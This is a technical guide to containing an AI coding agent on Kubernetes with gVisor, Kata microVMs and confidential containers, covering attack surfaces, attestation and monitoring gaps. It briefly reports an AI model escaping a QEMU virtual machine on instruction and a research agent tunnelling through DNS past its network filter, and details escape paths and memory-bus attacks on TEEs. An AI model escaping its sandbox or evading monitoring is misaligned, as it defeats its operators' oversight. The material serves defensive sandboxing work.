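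With Kata, the guest kernel handles `openat` much as the host kernel does for an ordinary container. If Kata shares the volume as a directory, the guest kernel can't read it directly, so its virtio-fs driver writes a request into memory shared with the host. On the host, the helper program virtiofsd reads the request and opens the file with a system call to the host kernel.

Kata can also attach the volume as a virtual disk. The guest kernel then runs the file system driver and sends the host only requests to read or write numbered blocks. Access to the volume doesn't go through virtiofsd, and the host doesn't have to interpret file names and permissions from the guest. But two virtual machines can't safely write to an ordinary file system on the same disk at once.

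An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine, but can then send malformed requests to virtiofsd, to the virtual machine monitor (VMM), which emulates the machine's devices, and to KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. Exploiting a flaw in virtiofsd or the VMM gives the attacker control of a process on the node, which SELinux can still confine with the type `container_kvm_t`. A flaw in KVM can give the attacker direct control of the host kernel.

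| Set-up | Host code the attacker can reach | What it usually takes to control the node |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel, through every call that seccomp allows | One flaw in the host kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host kernel through the calls the Sentry may make | A flaw in the Sentry and one in the host kernel |
| Kata with a shared directory | KVM, the VMM's devices, virtiofsd | Control of the guest kernel, then either a flaw in KVM or one in the VMM or virtiofsd plus a way past that process's limits |
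| Kata with a virtual disk | KVM, the VMM's devices | The same, without virtiofsd as a target |

### Whether a virtual machine is stronger than gVisor

gVisor's own introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, though an expensive one. gVisor's *Security Model* is more sceptical. It points out that code for emulating a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that the programs supporting a virtual machine on the host often run without a sandbox. It therefore warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer.

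Red Hat recommends Kata for any workload that may run AI-generated code, while Google Cloud builds gVisor into its managed service for agents and offers Kata as a plug-in. Each company sells or develops the technology it recommends. For a coding agent, the choice often depends on practical matters, such as whether the nodes can run virtual machines and whether the project's tests work in gVisor.

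Anthropic uses both gVisor and virtual machines. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, the company's chat service, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own temporary file system, and nothing runs on the user's computer. The main danger is therefore to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers, as it would be for a company running the coding agent for several clients. Anthropic reasoned that well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor since long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic's reviewers could concentrate on the newer code around it. Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's own computer, runs code in a full virtual machine.

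### How Kata builds a pod

To start a Kata pod, containerd calls Kata's runtime, which starts a VMM with a guest kernel that comes with Kata. Inside the virtual machine, a small program called kata-agent (unrelated to AI agents) creates the pod's containers using the guest kernel's namespaces and control groups. The runtime sends it instructions over vsock, a direct connection between a virtual machine and its host that doesn't use the network.

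Kata Containers gives each pod, rather than each container, its own virtual machine. A helper that holds a password still needs its own pod, because in the agent's pod it would share the agent's guest kernel.

The virtual machine normally runs on the node, but on OpenShift it can also run elsewhere, using what Red Hat calls peer pods. Kata's runtime then has a cloud provider or another host create the machine, which helps when the nodes can't run virtual machines themselves.

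### QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker

Kata supports several VMMs. They all use KVM to run the guest's code on the processor, but they differ in which devices they provide.

| | QEMU | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | C | Rust | Rust |
| Shares host directories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds devices, memory or processors while running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the guest a physical device | Yes | Yes | No |
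| Supports all of Kubernetes' runtime interface | Yes | Yes | Partly |

QEMU can emulate a wide range of hardware and works on the most processor types of the three. Cloud Hypervisor provides fewer devices and gives each of its threads a separate seccomp filter. Firecracker, which Amazon created for its Lambda service, offers a Kata guest only a disk, a network card and a vsock connection.

A device in a virtual machine is mostly code on the host that reads what the guest sends. An emulated graphics card, for example, has to interpret drawing commands, and a mistake in that code could let the guest write to the VMM's memory. The agent's tests don't need a screen, so leaving out the graphics card removes a target without affecting them. Firecracker has less device code overall and is written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that are easy to make in C.

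Firecracker has several limitations in exchange. It doesn't support shared directories, so containerd must store container images in a format that can be attached to the guest as a virtual disk. The coding agent also couldn't use a package cache that the node shares as a directory. The guest's memory can't be increased if a build turns out to need more, and the guest can't use a physical GPU.

Kata recommends a fourth VMM, Dragonball, for most users. It is also written in Rust and supports shared directories and hotplugging, but it runs in the same process as Kata's runtime. An attacker who broke into Dragonball would therefore be in the runtime, whereas QEMU is a separate process that the node can confine more tightly.

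### An escape test and its consequences

The choice of VMM can matter against a capable attacker. In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that an AI model specialised in cybersecurity escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine, but not Firecracker in the time it had.

The host was one researcher's development machine, not a hardened Kubernetes node, and the researcher had told the model to escape, so we can't infer from the result how often a coding agent would get out of Kata. But the result does mean that a virtual machine alone isn't enough if we assume an attacker chooses the agent's next command, especially if the attacker has a model like this one to help.

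Nodes need security updates quickly. Trail of Bits warns that slow-moving Linux distributions can leave known flaws open, including some that nobody had labelled as security problems. Kata packages its own VMMs and guest kernel, so updating the distribution isn't enough. Kata's documentation lists Firecracker 1.12.1, while Tracekit Box, a separate project from October 2026, uses 1.17.0. Administrators should follow security notices for the VMM as well as for Kata, though an older version number alone doesn't prove that a fix is missing.

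The second is to give each guest as few devices and connections as possible. Firecracker is worth trying for agents that don't need a GPU or shared directories. Teams that stay with QEMU should leave out displays, USB and other hardware the agent doesn't use.

The third is to delete each guest after a single job. An attacker then has less time to search for a flaw, and any changes made to the guest kernel disappear with the machine. In a panel discussion reported by Superuser, Hema Bontha of NVIDIA described this as a short loop of starting an agent, running it, and killing it. But anything on a persistent volume survives. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in an agent's saved notes or project files takes effect again each time the agent loads them. The coding agent can avoid this by downloading a fresh copy of the repository for every pull request.

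### A guest without a network card

A microVM can also do without a network card. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that runs each coding job in a Firecracker guest whose only connection to the outside is vsock. The host offers three numbered ports on it:

- Port 1024 carries commands from the host to the guest, and the results back.
- Port 1025 carries the guest's web requests to a proxy on the host.
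- Port 1026 delivers the guest's settings once, at startup, and then closes.

When the agent installs a package, its request goes to a small forwarder inside the guest, which passes it to the proxy through port 1025. The proxy checks the destination against a list, looks up the address itself and refuses private and cloud metadata addresses. If the destination isn't on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

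The guest can't send network packets, so it can't make DNS queries either. This closes the DNS route that an ordinary NetworkPolicy leaves open. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which its network filter didn't cover.

The guest receives a copy of the source code without the Git history or common credential files. The guest returns its changes as a patch, and the host checks each file before writing it to the real repository. API keys stay on the host, where the proxy inserts them into requests to approved destinations.

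Tracekit Box is an early version, and the evidence for it comes from its developer's own tests. All 13 end-to-end checks passed, and automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which the developer fixed. Tracekit Box runs on a single host and doesn't use the jailer, Firecracker's tool for confining the VMM process.

Kubernetes requires every pod to have a network address, so a team can't get this design by choosing a RuntimeClass. The closest equivalent is a Kata pod whose NetworkPolicy permits traffic only to an egress proxy. The guest still has a network card, so there is more code to attack and the protection depends on the network plugin.

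### Preparing the nodes

gVisor's default mode works on nearly any Linux node, including a rented virtual machine. Its alternative mode uses KVM, but is generally slower on a node that is itself a virtual machine.

Kata needs either a physical machine or nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. Many cloud providers offer nested virtualization only on certain machine types. Kata Containers includes a command, `kata-check`, that tests whether a node is suitable:

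```
ls -l /dev/kvm           # the device must exist
kata-runtime kata-check  # should report that the system can run Kata
```

If the node is a virtual machine on the company's own hardware, the physical host must have nested virtualization turned on. On an Intel host, `cat /sys/module/kvm_intel/parameters/nested` should print `Y` or `1`. On an AMD host, the path has `kvm_amd` in place of `kvm_intel`.

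After installing gVisor, an administrator has to tell containerd about it. On containerd 2, the entry in its configuration file looks like this:

```toml
[plugins.'io.containerd.cri.v1.runtime'.containerd.runtimes.runsc]
  runtime_type = 'io.containerd.runsc.v1'
```

`runsc` is the name of gVisor's runtime program. A RuntimeClass then connects a name that pods can use to the entry on the node:

```yaml
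apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    example.com/gvisor: "true"
```

The `handler` must match the last part of the containerd entry. The node selector keeps these pods on nodes labeled `example.com/gvisor=true`, a label the administrator should add only where gVisor is installed. A RuntimeClass can also declare the extra memory that the sandbox itself needs, so the scheduler doesn't put too many pods on one node.

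The coding agent's specification already contains `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. For Kata with QEMU, the usual runtime class name is `kata-qemu`. Managed services use their own names, such as `kata-vm-isolation` on Microsoft's AKS, where Cloud Hypervisor runs the pods on Microsoft's hypervisor.

### Agent Sandbox, templates and warm pools

A company that starts a new pod for every pull request needs a way to create, track and delete those pods. Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes extension for agent workspaces, does this with four kinds of object. A `Sandbox` is one pod with a stable name and, if needed, persistent storage. A `SandboxTemplate` holds the settings for many similar sandboxes. A `SandboxWarmPool` keeps some sandboxes running in advance, and a `SandboxClaim` takes one from the pool, which avoids waiting for a pod to start.

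Agent Sandbox's *Overview* states that the extension leaves isolation to the runtime that the RuntimeClass selects. Without such a runtime, a "sandbox" is an ordinary container on the host kernel.

The overview gives v1.0.2 as the version to install. The current API version is `v1beta1`, and Agent Sandbox's *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide* notes that release 1.0.0 removed `v1alpha1`. Older examples therefore fail on a new cluster, including the one in the project's own guide to Kata. Clusters with stored `v1alpha1` objects must first upgrade to a 0.5 release and convert them. This command should print only `v1beta1`:

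```
kubectl get crd sandboxes.agents.x-k8s.io \
  -o jsonpath='{.status.storedVersions}'
```

A set-up for the coding agent could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  networkPolicyManagement: Unmanaged
  podTemplate:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: coding-agent
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
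      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      # followed by the rest of the coding agent's pod specification
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata:
  name: coding-agents
  namespace: agents
spec:
  replicas: 3
  sandboxTemplateRef:
    name: coding-agent
  updateStrategy:
    type: Recreate
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
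metadata:
  name: pull-request-1042
  namespace: agents
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: coding-agents
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: Delete
```

By default, Agent Sandbox creates a NetworkPolicy that blocks internal addresses but allows the whole public internet. Network policies only add permissions, so this default would undo a policy that limits the agent to its Git host and model API. With the line `networkPolicyManagement: Unmanaged`, only the team's own policies apply, so they must exist before the pool starts.

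If a team first runs its agents without gVisor and later adds the `runtimeClassName` line to the template, the pods already waiting in the pool keep their old runtime under the default strategy, `OnReplenish`, and the next claims receive them. `Recreate` replaces the waiting pods. Neither strategy changes pods that are already claimed.

Templates also leave out the service account token unless the author asks for it. A `Sandbox` created without a template doesn't get this protection, so it is safer to keep the explicit line.

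Warm pools limit how an agent can receive its credentials. Kubernetes fixes a pod's environment variables when it creates the pod, so a claim can't add a Git token to the environment of a running pod. If the template allows a claim to set variables, Agent Sandbox starts a new pod for that claim, and the pool saves no time. A proxy that holds the token avoids this delay and keeps the token out of the pod.

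### Proving which kernel a pod uses

The Agent Sandbox guides check a pod by printing its `runtimeClassName`. *Kata Containers Isolation*, for example, lists `kata-qemu` as the expected output. This field shows only which runtime the pod requested, so confirming which one it got requires checking the kernel it is running on.

For gVisor, the simplest test is to read the kernel log from inside the pod:

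```
kubectl -n agents exec coding-agent -- dmesg
```

The output should begin with "Starting gVisor..." and continue with joke messages, such as one about forking spaghetti code. The Sentry generates these messages on request. In an ordinary container, the same command typically prints "Operation not permitted" or the node's real log.

For Kata, it is better to compare boot IDs. Linux generates a random one each time a kernel starts, and Kubernetes records the node's:

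```
kubectl -n agents exec coding-agent -- \
  cat /proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id
NODE=$(kubectl -n agents get pod coding-agent \
  -o jsonpath='{.spec.nodeName}')
kubectl get node "$NODE" -o jsonpath='{.status.nodeInfo.bootID}'
```

If the two IDs are the same, the pod runs on the host kernel. Comparing kernel versions with `uname -r` is less reliable, because the guest and the node could have the same version.

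Code that has taken over a pod can fake the output of commands inside it. The tests should therefore run in a fresh pod before the agent reads anything from outside. A test from the node's side is harder to fake. First start a process with an unusual argument in the pod, and then look for it on the node:

```
kubectl -n agents exec coding-agent -- sleep 98765   # first terminal
ps -e -o args | grep '^sleep 98765'                  # on the node
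```

The second command finds the process if the pod is an ordinary container. With gVisor or Kata it finds nothing, because the process exists only in the other kernel's process table.

A team can also make the pod test itself each time it starts. An init container runs before the pod's main containers and in the same sandbox, and if it fails, they don't start. For gVisor:

```yaml
initContainers:
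- name: kernel-check
  image: registry.internal/coding-agent:1.0
  command: ["sh", "-c", "dmesg | grep -q 'Starting gVisor'"]
  securityContext:
    allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
    capabilities:
      drop: ["ALL"]
```

### How a pod ends up on the host kernel

A pod doesn't start if it names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist or one whose handler is missing on the node, so these mistakes are easy to notice. The dangerous mistakes leave the agent working normally on the host kernel.

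The most likely cause is a pod specification without the `runtimeClassName` line. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can refuse such pods, but it can't detect an error on the node. For example, an administrator might copy containerd's entry for the ordinary runtime, rename it `runsc` and forget to change `runtime_type`. A pod would then request gVisor, pass admission and run as an ordinary container. Old pods in a warm pool are another cause. gVisor's developers also warn that an attack on containerd could make it start a container without gVisor. The init container above would detect the first three problems, as long as the specification that reaches the node contains it.

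### Software and devices that stop working

gVisor can run only software whose system calls the Sentry implements. Most test suites use common ones, but a project that loads programs into the kernel for tracing, or that controls hardware through specialised calls, may fail. The error often looks like a fault in the project, and the coding agent might then "fix" code that was correct. It helps to run the project's existing tests in gVisor before giving the agent any work. Kata's guest kernel is real Linux and accepts more software, although it may lack a module that the node's kernel has.

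Tuning gVisor for speed can also cause errors. By default, gVisor checks whether anything outside the sandbox has changed files on a mounted volume. The option `--file-access-mounts=exclusive` turns these checks off for all mounted volumes in the sandbox. If another pod then changes files in the agent's workspace, the agent may read outdated contents or damage the data.

`kubectl port-forward`, which developers use to reach a program in a pod, doesn't work with either runtime, according to Agent Sandbox's guides. The project provides a router that forwards web requests to the right sandbox instead. Under a default-deny policy, the agent's pod needs an ingress rule allowing traffic from the router.

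The coding agent doesn't need a GPU, because its model runs behind a web service, but an agent that trains or tests models might. Kata can give a guest a physical GPU, though its documentation is inconsistent about which VMMs are suitable. One page lists device passthrough for QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Dragonball, but Kata Containers' *Hypervisors* marks only QEMU as supporting GPUs. QEMU is the safer choice, since the project concentrates its GPU work there. gVisor has an option for NVIDIA GPUs that forwards the agent's requests to the driver on the host. This exposes part of a large and complicated driver to the agent again, so the option should be off for agents that don't need a GPU.

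### Attacks that a second kernel doesn't stop

A second kernel does not restrict what the pod is allowed to use or contact, such as its Git token, mounted volumes and approved network addresses.

Attacks that exploit the processor can also work. In a side-channel attack, a program infers another program's data from small effects on shared hardware, such as how long a memory access takes. The Sentry intercepts system calls, but the agent's code still runs directly on the processor, as it does in a virtual machine. gVisor's developers cite one processor flaw, L1TF, that could let one virtual machine read another's data when both run on the same processor core. Protecting against these attacks requires updating the host kernel and the processor's firmware, or keeping different customers' agents on separate machines.

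Nor does a second kernel replace the memory and processor limits in the pod's specification, which the host enforces from outside the sandbox.

### What the node can no longer see

Companies often install endpoint-monitoring software, which checks the programs on a computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine, and the isolation that contained it also prevented the software from monitoring the programs and files inside. The software could detect only a single process, the virtual machine itself.

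Anthropic responded by letting administrators download a log of events afterwards. It acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring and advises other developers to plan for the question early.

A monitoring tool that watches system calls on a Kubernetes node has the same problem. With an ordinary container, it can report that the coding agent started `curl` or read a credentials file. With Kata, it can observe only what the VMM and its helpers do. With gVisor, it records the Sentry's calls, and gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that even inspecting the sandbox's network connections requires entering the sandbox. gVisor has its own monitoring feature that reports what the agent's processes do. Because the Sentry produces these reports, injected code can't change them unless it first takes over the Sentry.

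Running the monitoring tool inside a Kata guest recovers the missing details, but an attacker who controls the guest kernel can switch the tool off or feed it false data. On the panel that Superuser covered, Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA asked whether anyone could rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Janet Kuo of Google, who works on Kubernetes, said that logging should therefore happen entirely outside the sandbox. Agent Sandbox logs from outside when a sandbox starts, stops or changes, but these logs don't show which commands ran in it.

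One way to record the commands is to split the coding agent in two. The part that talks to the model runs in its own pod and logs each command before sending it to the sandbox. The split also keeps the model's API key away from the generated code. Anthropic moved the equivalent part of Cowork out of the virtual machine because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start.

The log contains only the commands the outer part sends. If the agent runs `npm install` and a malicious package starts ten more programs, the log shows only the `npm install` command. Tracekit Box has the same gap. An egress proxy can still record where those programs try to connect, and the host can compare the workspace before and after the job to find the files they changed.

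## Confidential containers, which protect a pod from its host

A confidential container protects the agent's data from whoever operates the node. For the coding agent, that data includes the private source code, the Git token, the model API key and the prompts. Admission rules, SELinux labels, network policies and a second kernel instead protect the node and its other pods from the agent.

A confidential container is a Kata pod whose virtual machine runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that encrypts the machine's memory so that the host can't read it. The processor can also sign a record of the software the machine started with, so that the pod's owner can check that software remotely, which is called attestation. *An overview of confidential containers on OpenShift bare metal* (Banerjee, Milleri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner then no longer has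 to trust the host, the hypervisor or the cluster's operators.

### What it adds against the agent

A confidential container offers little more protection against a hijacked agent than an ordinary microVM. NVIDIA, which publishes a reference design for confidential containers, warns that they don't protect against threats inside the virtual machine, where a hijacked agent runs. The agent can still use its Git token, connect to any address the network policy allows and send malformed requests to the VMM.

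Confidential containers can slightly weaken containment. Red Hat's and NVIDIA's set-ups both use QEMU, so a team that chose Firecracker for its small number of devices would have to switch to QEMU. Red Hat also sells a separate product for containing agents. *What's new in Red Hat OpenShift confidential computing and sandboxing* (Entenza, Adam and colleagues, 2026) presents confidential containers as protection for models and data, and Agent Sandbox on Kata as the place to run untrusted code.

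Confidential containers have one real benefit when several agents share a node. If agent A escapes from its pod and takes over the host kernel, it could read agent B's memory if B runs in an ordinary container or microVM. If B runs in a confidential container, its memory stays encrypted, and A has only the access that a hostile node operator would have.

### Memory encryption and integrity

AMD's version of the technology is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both give each virtual machine its own encryption key, which the host's software can't read. When the agent opens `orders.py`, the processor handles the plain text internally and encrypts it on the way to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies that memory from the host gets only ciphertext. Both also hide the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses.

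Encryption doesn't stop the host from tampering with memory. An ordinary hypervisor decides which physical page appears at each address in the guest, so it could swap two pages or restore an old copy of one. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where the page belongs, and the processor refuses accesses that break the table's rules. In TDX, the TDX module maps private pages for the guest. The module is a program signed by Intel that runs in a protected mode of the processor.

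These checks apply to software on the host. They don't detect a memory module that returns an old value with valid encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that chip makers gave up some integrity and replay protection when they moved TEEs from PCs to servers. The encryption is also deterministic:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)
```

If the agent writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the key.

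The host still carries the guest's network packets and disk requests. The guest puts these in unencrypted memory that it shares with the host, so it has to encrypt anything secret in them first. The host can also stop the virtual machine at any time.

### Attestation for one agent pod

The company needs to know that the pod runs in a real TEE with the right software before it sends any secrets there. The Confidential Containers project does this with Trustee, a set of three services that the company runs somewhere it trusts:

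- The Key Broker Service (KBS) receives requests from guests and releases secrets.
- The Attestation Service checks the evidence that a guest presents.
- The Reference Value Provider Service stores the measurements that the company expects.

Two more programs run in the guest, as Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* explains. The Attestation Agent collects the evidence, and the Confidential Data Hub fetches secrets for the containers. For the coding agent, the process goes like this:

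1. On its own machines, the company calculates hashes of the guest's firmware, kernel and initial file system (initrd) and stores them as reference values. It puts the Git token in the KBS under a path such as `default/coding-agent/git-token`.
2. Kata starts the virtual machine. Before any of the guest's software runs, the processor measures what the host has loaded into the machine's memory.
3. The Attestation Agent contacts the KBS, which replies with a random number. The processor then signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and a public key that the guest has just created.
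4. The Attestation Service checks that the signature leads back to AMD or Intel and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. If the result satisfies the KBS's policy, the KBS encrypts the Git token with the guest's public key and sends it. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report, and only this guest can decrypt the token.

The comparison in the fourth step matters as much as the signature. kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) notes that a signed report shows the measurements came from a genuine TEE, but this isn't enough to trust the workload. An attacker can also start a malicious guest in a genuine TEE.

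The measurements also cover initdata, a small configuration file that comes with the pod. It contains Trustee's address, the rules for container images and the limits on what the host may request. The file travels through the Kubernetes API as an annotation, so a cluster administrator can change it, but any change alters the measurement. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers* calculates the reference value for initdata in two steps, here with SHA-256:

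```
h     = SHA-256(initdata.toml)
PCR8  = SHA-256(32 zero bytes followed by h)
```

### One changed byte in the guest image

Suppose an administrator at the hosting company wants to read the source code and changes one byte in the guest's initrd to disable a check in one of its programs. The guest still starts in a genuine TEE, and the processor signs a genuine report.

The hash in that report is completely different, however. For comparison, the SHA-256 hash of `hello` starts with `2cf24dba` and that of `Hello` starts with `185f8db3`, although only one byte has changed. The administrator can't put the old hash back because the processor produces the report. The Attestation Service finds no matching reference value, and a KBS policy that requires a match refuses the request. NVIDIA's *Attestation* shows how a refusal appears to the client, in an example where the client had no valid evidence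 at all:

```
error_type: ".../kbs/errors/PolicyDeny"
detail: "Access denied by policy"
Error: request unauthorized
```

The altered guest may keep running, but without the Git token it can't download the private repository. Attestation protects only what the company holds back until the check succeeds, so the administrator could still read the token if it were in the pod's specification.

A legitimate update causes the same refusal. When a new Kata release changes the initrd, the company has to register the new hash before it updates the nodes, or every new agent will start without its token. Red Hat warns against building the initrd on a worker node, because a compromised node could alter the file before anyone measured it.

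The example also assumes that the measurement covers the file containing the byte. In June 2026, Banerjee and colleagues still listed integrity protection for the Kata virtual machine image as planned work on OpenShift. Teams that start guests from a disk image should check whether changing that image changes the measurement.

### Container images inside the guest

Normally the node downloads a pod's container images, and a hostile node could replace them. With confidential containers, the guest downloads the images itself. The measured initrd doesn't contain the coding agent's image, so the guest has to check the image's signature using a rule that initdata refers to. Without that rule, the guest could pass attestation and still run an image from someone outside the company.

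On OpenShift, the guest unpacks the image into its own memory. The default size of 2 GB is too small for most coding agents. If the image takes up 3 GB, the workspace 8 GB, `/tmp` 1 GB and the agent's programs 4 GB, the virtual machine needs 16 GB:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.cc_init_data: <initdata>
    io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.default_memory: "16384"
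spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-cc
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.internal/coding-agent:1.0
    resources:
      requests:
        memory: 16384M
      limits:
        memory: 16384M
```

The Kubernetes scheduler reads how much memory the machine uses from the `resources` lines. On bare metal, the guest's downloads also go through the pod's network, so a default-deny policy needs rules that allow traffic to the registry and Trustee.

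Banerjee and colleagues note that the node has access to the credentials for a private registry. A node operator could use them to download the same image, so the image shouldn't contain secrets. Encrypted images would solve this. NVIDIA's design supports them, but support in CRI-O, OpenShift's container runtime, was still in progress in June.

### What the host may ask of the guest

The kubelet and the container runtime run on the host and control the pod by sending requests to kata-agent in the guest. `kubectl exec` is one such request. If the guest accepted it, a cluster administrator could open a shell in the pod and read the source code, even though the pod's memory is encrypted.

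A guest policy, written in a language called Rego, lists the requests that kata-agent accepts. These lines come from Red Hat's example:

```
package agent_policy
default CreateContainerRequest := true
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default ReadStreamRequest := false
default WriteStreamRequest := false
default SetPolicyRequest := false
```

The second `default` line turns off `kubectl exec`, which Red Hat calls the minimum requirement. The next two prevent the host from reading the containers' output or writing to their input, and the last one prevents it from replacing the policy. The first line lets the host ask for any container, with any command and environment variables, and only the image rules limit which program runs.

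The host can attack a pod through its environment variables alone. If the coding agent reads the model API's address from a variable, the host could replace it with the address of its own server, and the agent would send its prompts and source code there. NVIDIA warns that variables and ConfigMaps from Kubernetes remain untrusted unless they come through Trustee as sealed secrets, and that the host can also manipulate volume mounts. NVIDIA's design includes `genpolicy`, which generates a guest policy from the pod's specification so that the guest can refuse a container that differs from the specification.

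A sealed secret looks like an ordinary Kubernetes secret but contains only a path in the KBS. The guest replaces the path with the real value after attestation. In June, OpenShift didn't support signatures on these secrets, so an administrator could change the path to point to another value that the guest is allowed to fetch.

Blocking `kubectl exec` also breaks health checks that run a command in the container and any agent framework that sends commands to its sandbox this way. The agent's connection to the model needs to be encrypted all the way into the guest.

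### Disks, logs and network traffic

The node formats and mounts an ordinary persistent volume, so it can read every file. For the data to stay confidential, the node has to pass the volume to the guest as a raw disk, which the guest encrypts with LUKS, the standard Linux disk encryption, using a key from Trustee.

LUKS keeps a description of its encryption settings in a header on the disk, which the host can change. In October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed that eight confidential computing systems didn't check this header adequately. By changing it, a host could make the guest write its secrets without effective encryption. Attestation couldn't detect the attack, because the guest was running the software its owner had approved. To prevent it, the guest's storage software has to check the header's settings before using the disk, and teams should confirm that it does.

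In Red Hat's example of an encrypted volume, every container runs as privileged, including the application's own. Pod Security Admission would refuse that pod at Baseline level, and a hijacked agent with those privileges could interfere with the guest's own protections. The coding agent downloads a fresh repository for each job, so it can avoid the problem by keeping its workspace in the guest's memory:

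```yaml
volumes:
- name: workspace
  emptyDir:
    medium: Memory
    sizeLimit: 8Gi
```

Logs also need a new route. A container's standard output normally passes through the host to a file on the node, and the coding agent's output is full of commands and source code. Red Hat warns against writing sensitive data to standard output for this reason. The agent should send its logs over an encrypted connection to a collector the company controls. With `ReadStreamRequest` off, `kubectl logs` no longer shows the output.

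Encrypted connections also have to end inside the TEE. If an egress proxy that decrypts the agent's requests runs in an ordinary pod on a rented node, the node's operator can read the source code in them. The proxy needs its own confidential container or a machine that the company trusts. The Git host and the model API also receive the source code, and a confidential container doesn't protect it there.

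### Bare metal and peer pods

On bare metal, the confidential virtual machine runs on the node itself, which must be a physical server with a suitable AMD or Intel processor. With a peer pod, the virtual machine runs outside the node, usually at a cloud provider, but Kubernetes still treats the pod as running on the node.

| | Bare metal | Peer pod |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | On the node | In a separate cloud virtual machine |
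| OpenShift's RuntimeClass | `kata-cc` | `kata-remote` |
| Preparation | Turn on the TEE in the server's firmware and kernel; for TDX, also install Intel's attestation services | Give the cluster access to the cloud provider's API |
| Who has physical access | The company or whoever hosts its servers | The cloud provider |

Red Hat declared bare-metal support ready for production in April 2026, with release 1.12 of its sandboxed containers, though that release's manual still calls it a preview in one place. Installing the runtime restarts the worker nodes, which can take more than an hour.

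Peer pods have been available for longer, but on fewer clouds. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers*, for release 1.11, lists them as ready for production on Azure and gives no confidential option for AWS or Google Cloud. Administrators can set one initdata for all peer pods, and an annotation on a pod overrides it. The defaults also need checking, since Red Hat's *Deploying Confidential Containers on Azure*, written for the older release 1.8, warns that Secure Boot is off by default.

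A peer pod's virtual machine also has its own connection to the cloud network. An agent that takes over the guest kernel might use that connection to bypass the cluster's network policies, so the cloud's firewall should limit the connection too.

### Confidential GPUs

If the company runs the coding agent's model on rented servers to keep its prompts private, the prompts also pass through GPU memory, which the processor's TEE doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a TEE. According to *Protect data offloaded to GPU-accelerated environments with OpenShift sandboxed containers* (Carvalho, Banerjee and Zhang, 2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations include TEEs, and the next generation, Rubin, will too.

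Confidential GPUs became ready for production on OpenShift in August 2026, but only on bare metal. Entenza and colleagues still describe the Azure version as a preview. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for virtual machines with one GPU, and the B200 and a special mode of the H100 and H200 for virtual machines with several GPUs.

A server can't mix confidential and ordinary GPUs, and a virtual machine that needs more than one GPU has to take all of the server's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* adds that a confidential GPU can't be split between virtual machines, so a small model could occupy a whole GPU while using only part of it.

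Red Hat's *Discover* explains that, for GPU attestation, Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, which holds the reference values for the firmware. If the policy includes the GPU check, releasing the company's secrets also depends on that service.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. All three required physical access to the server.

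The first two worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used an active interposer that cost $50 to build. According to The Hacker News, the interposer behaved normally while the machine started, passed every check, and then redirected memory accesses to places the attacker controlled. Battering RAM broke both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs. WireTap used a passive interposer to read encrypted traffic. According to Intel, it matched repeated ciphertexts to known values, which works because the encryption is deterministic. Intel also says that both methods could reach SGX's attestation keys.

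TEE.fail extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier research estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a malicious operator already has.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
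| Battering RAM | Active interposer, $50 | DDR4 | Access to memory that SGX protects; also broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Passive interposer | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | DDR5 | Keys for signing false SGX and TDX reports; a signing key from inside an SEV-SNP guest |

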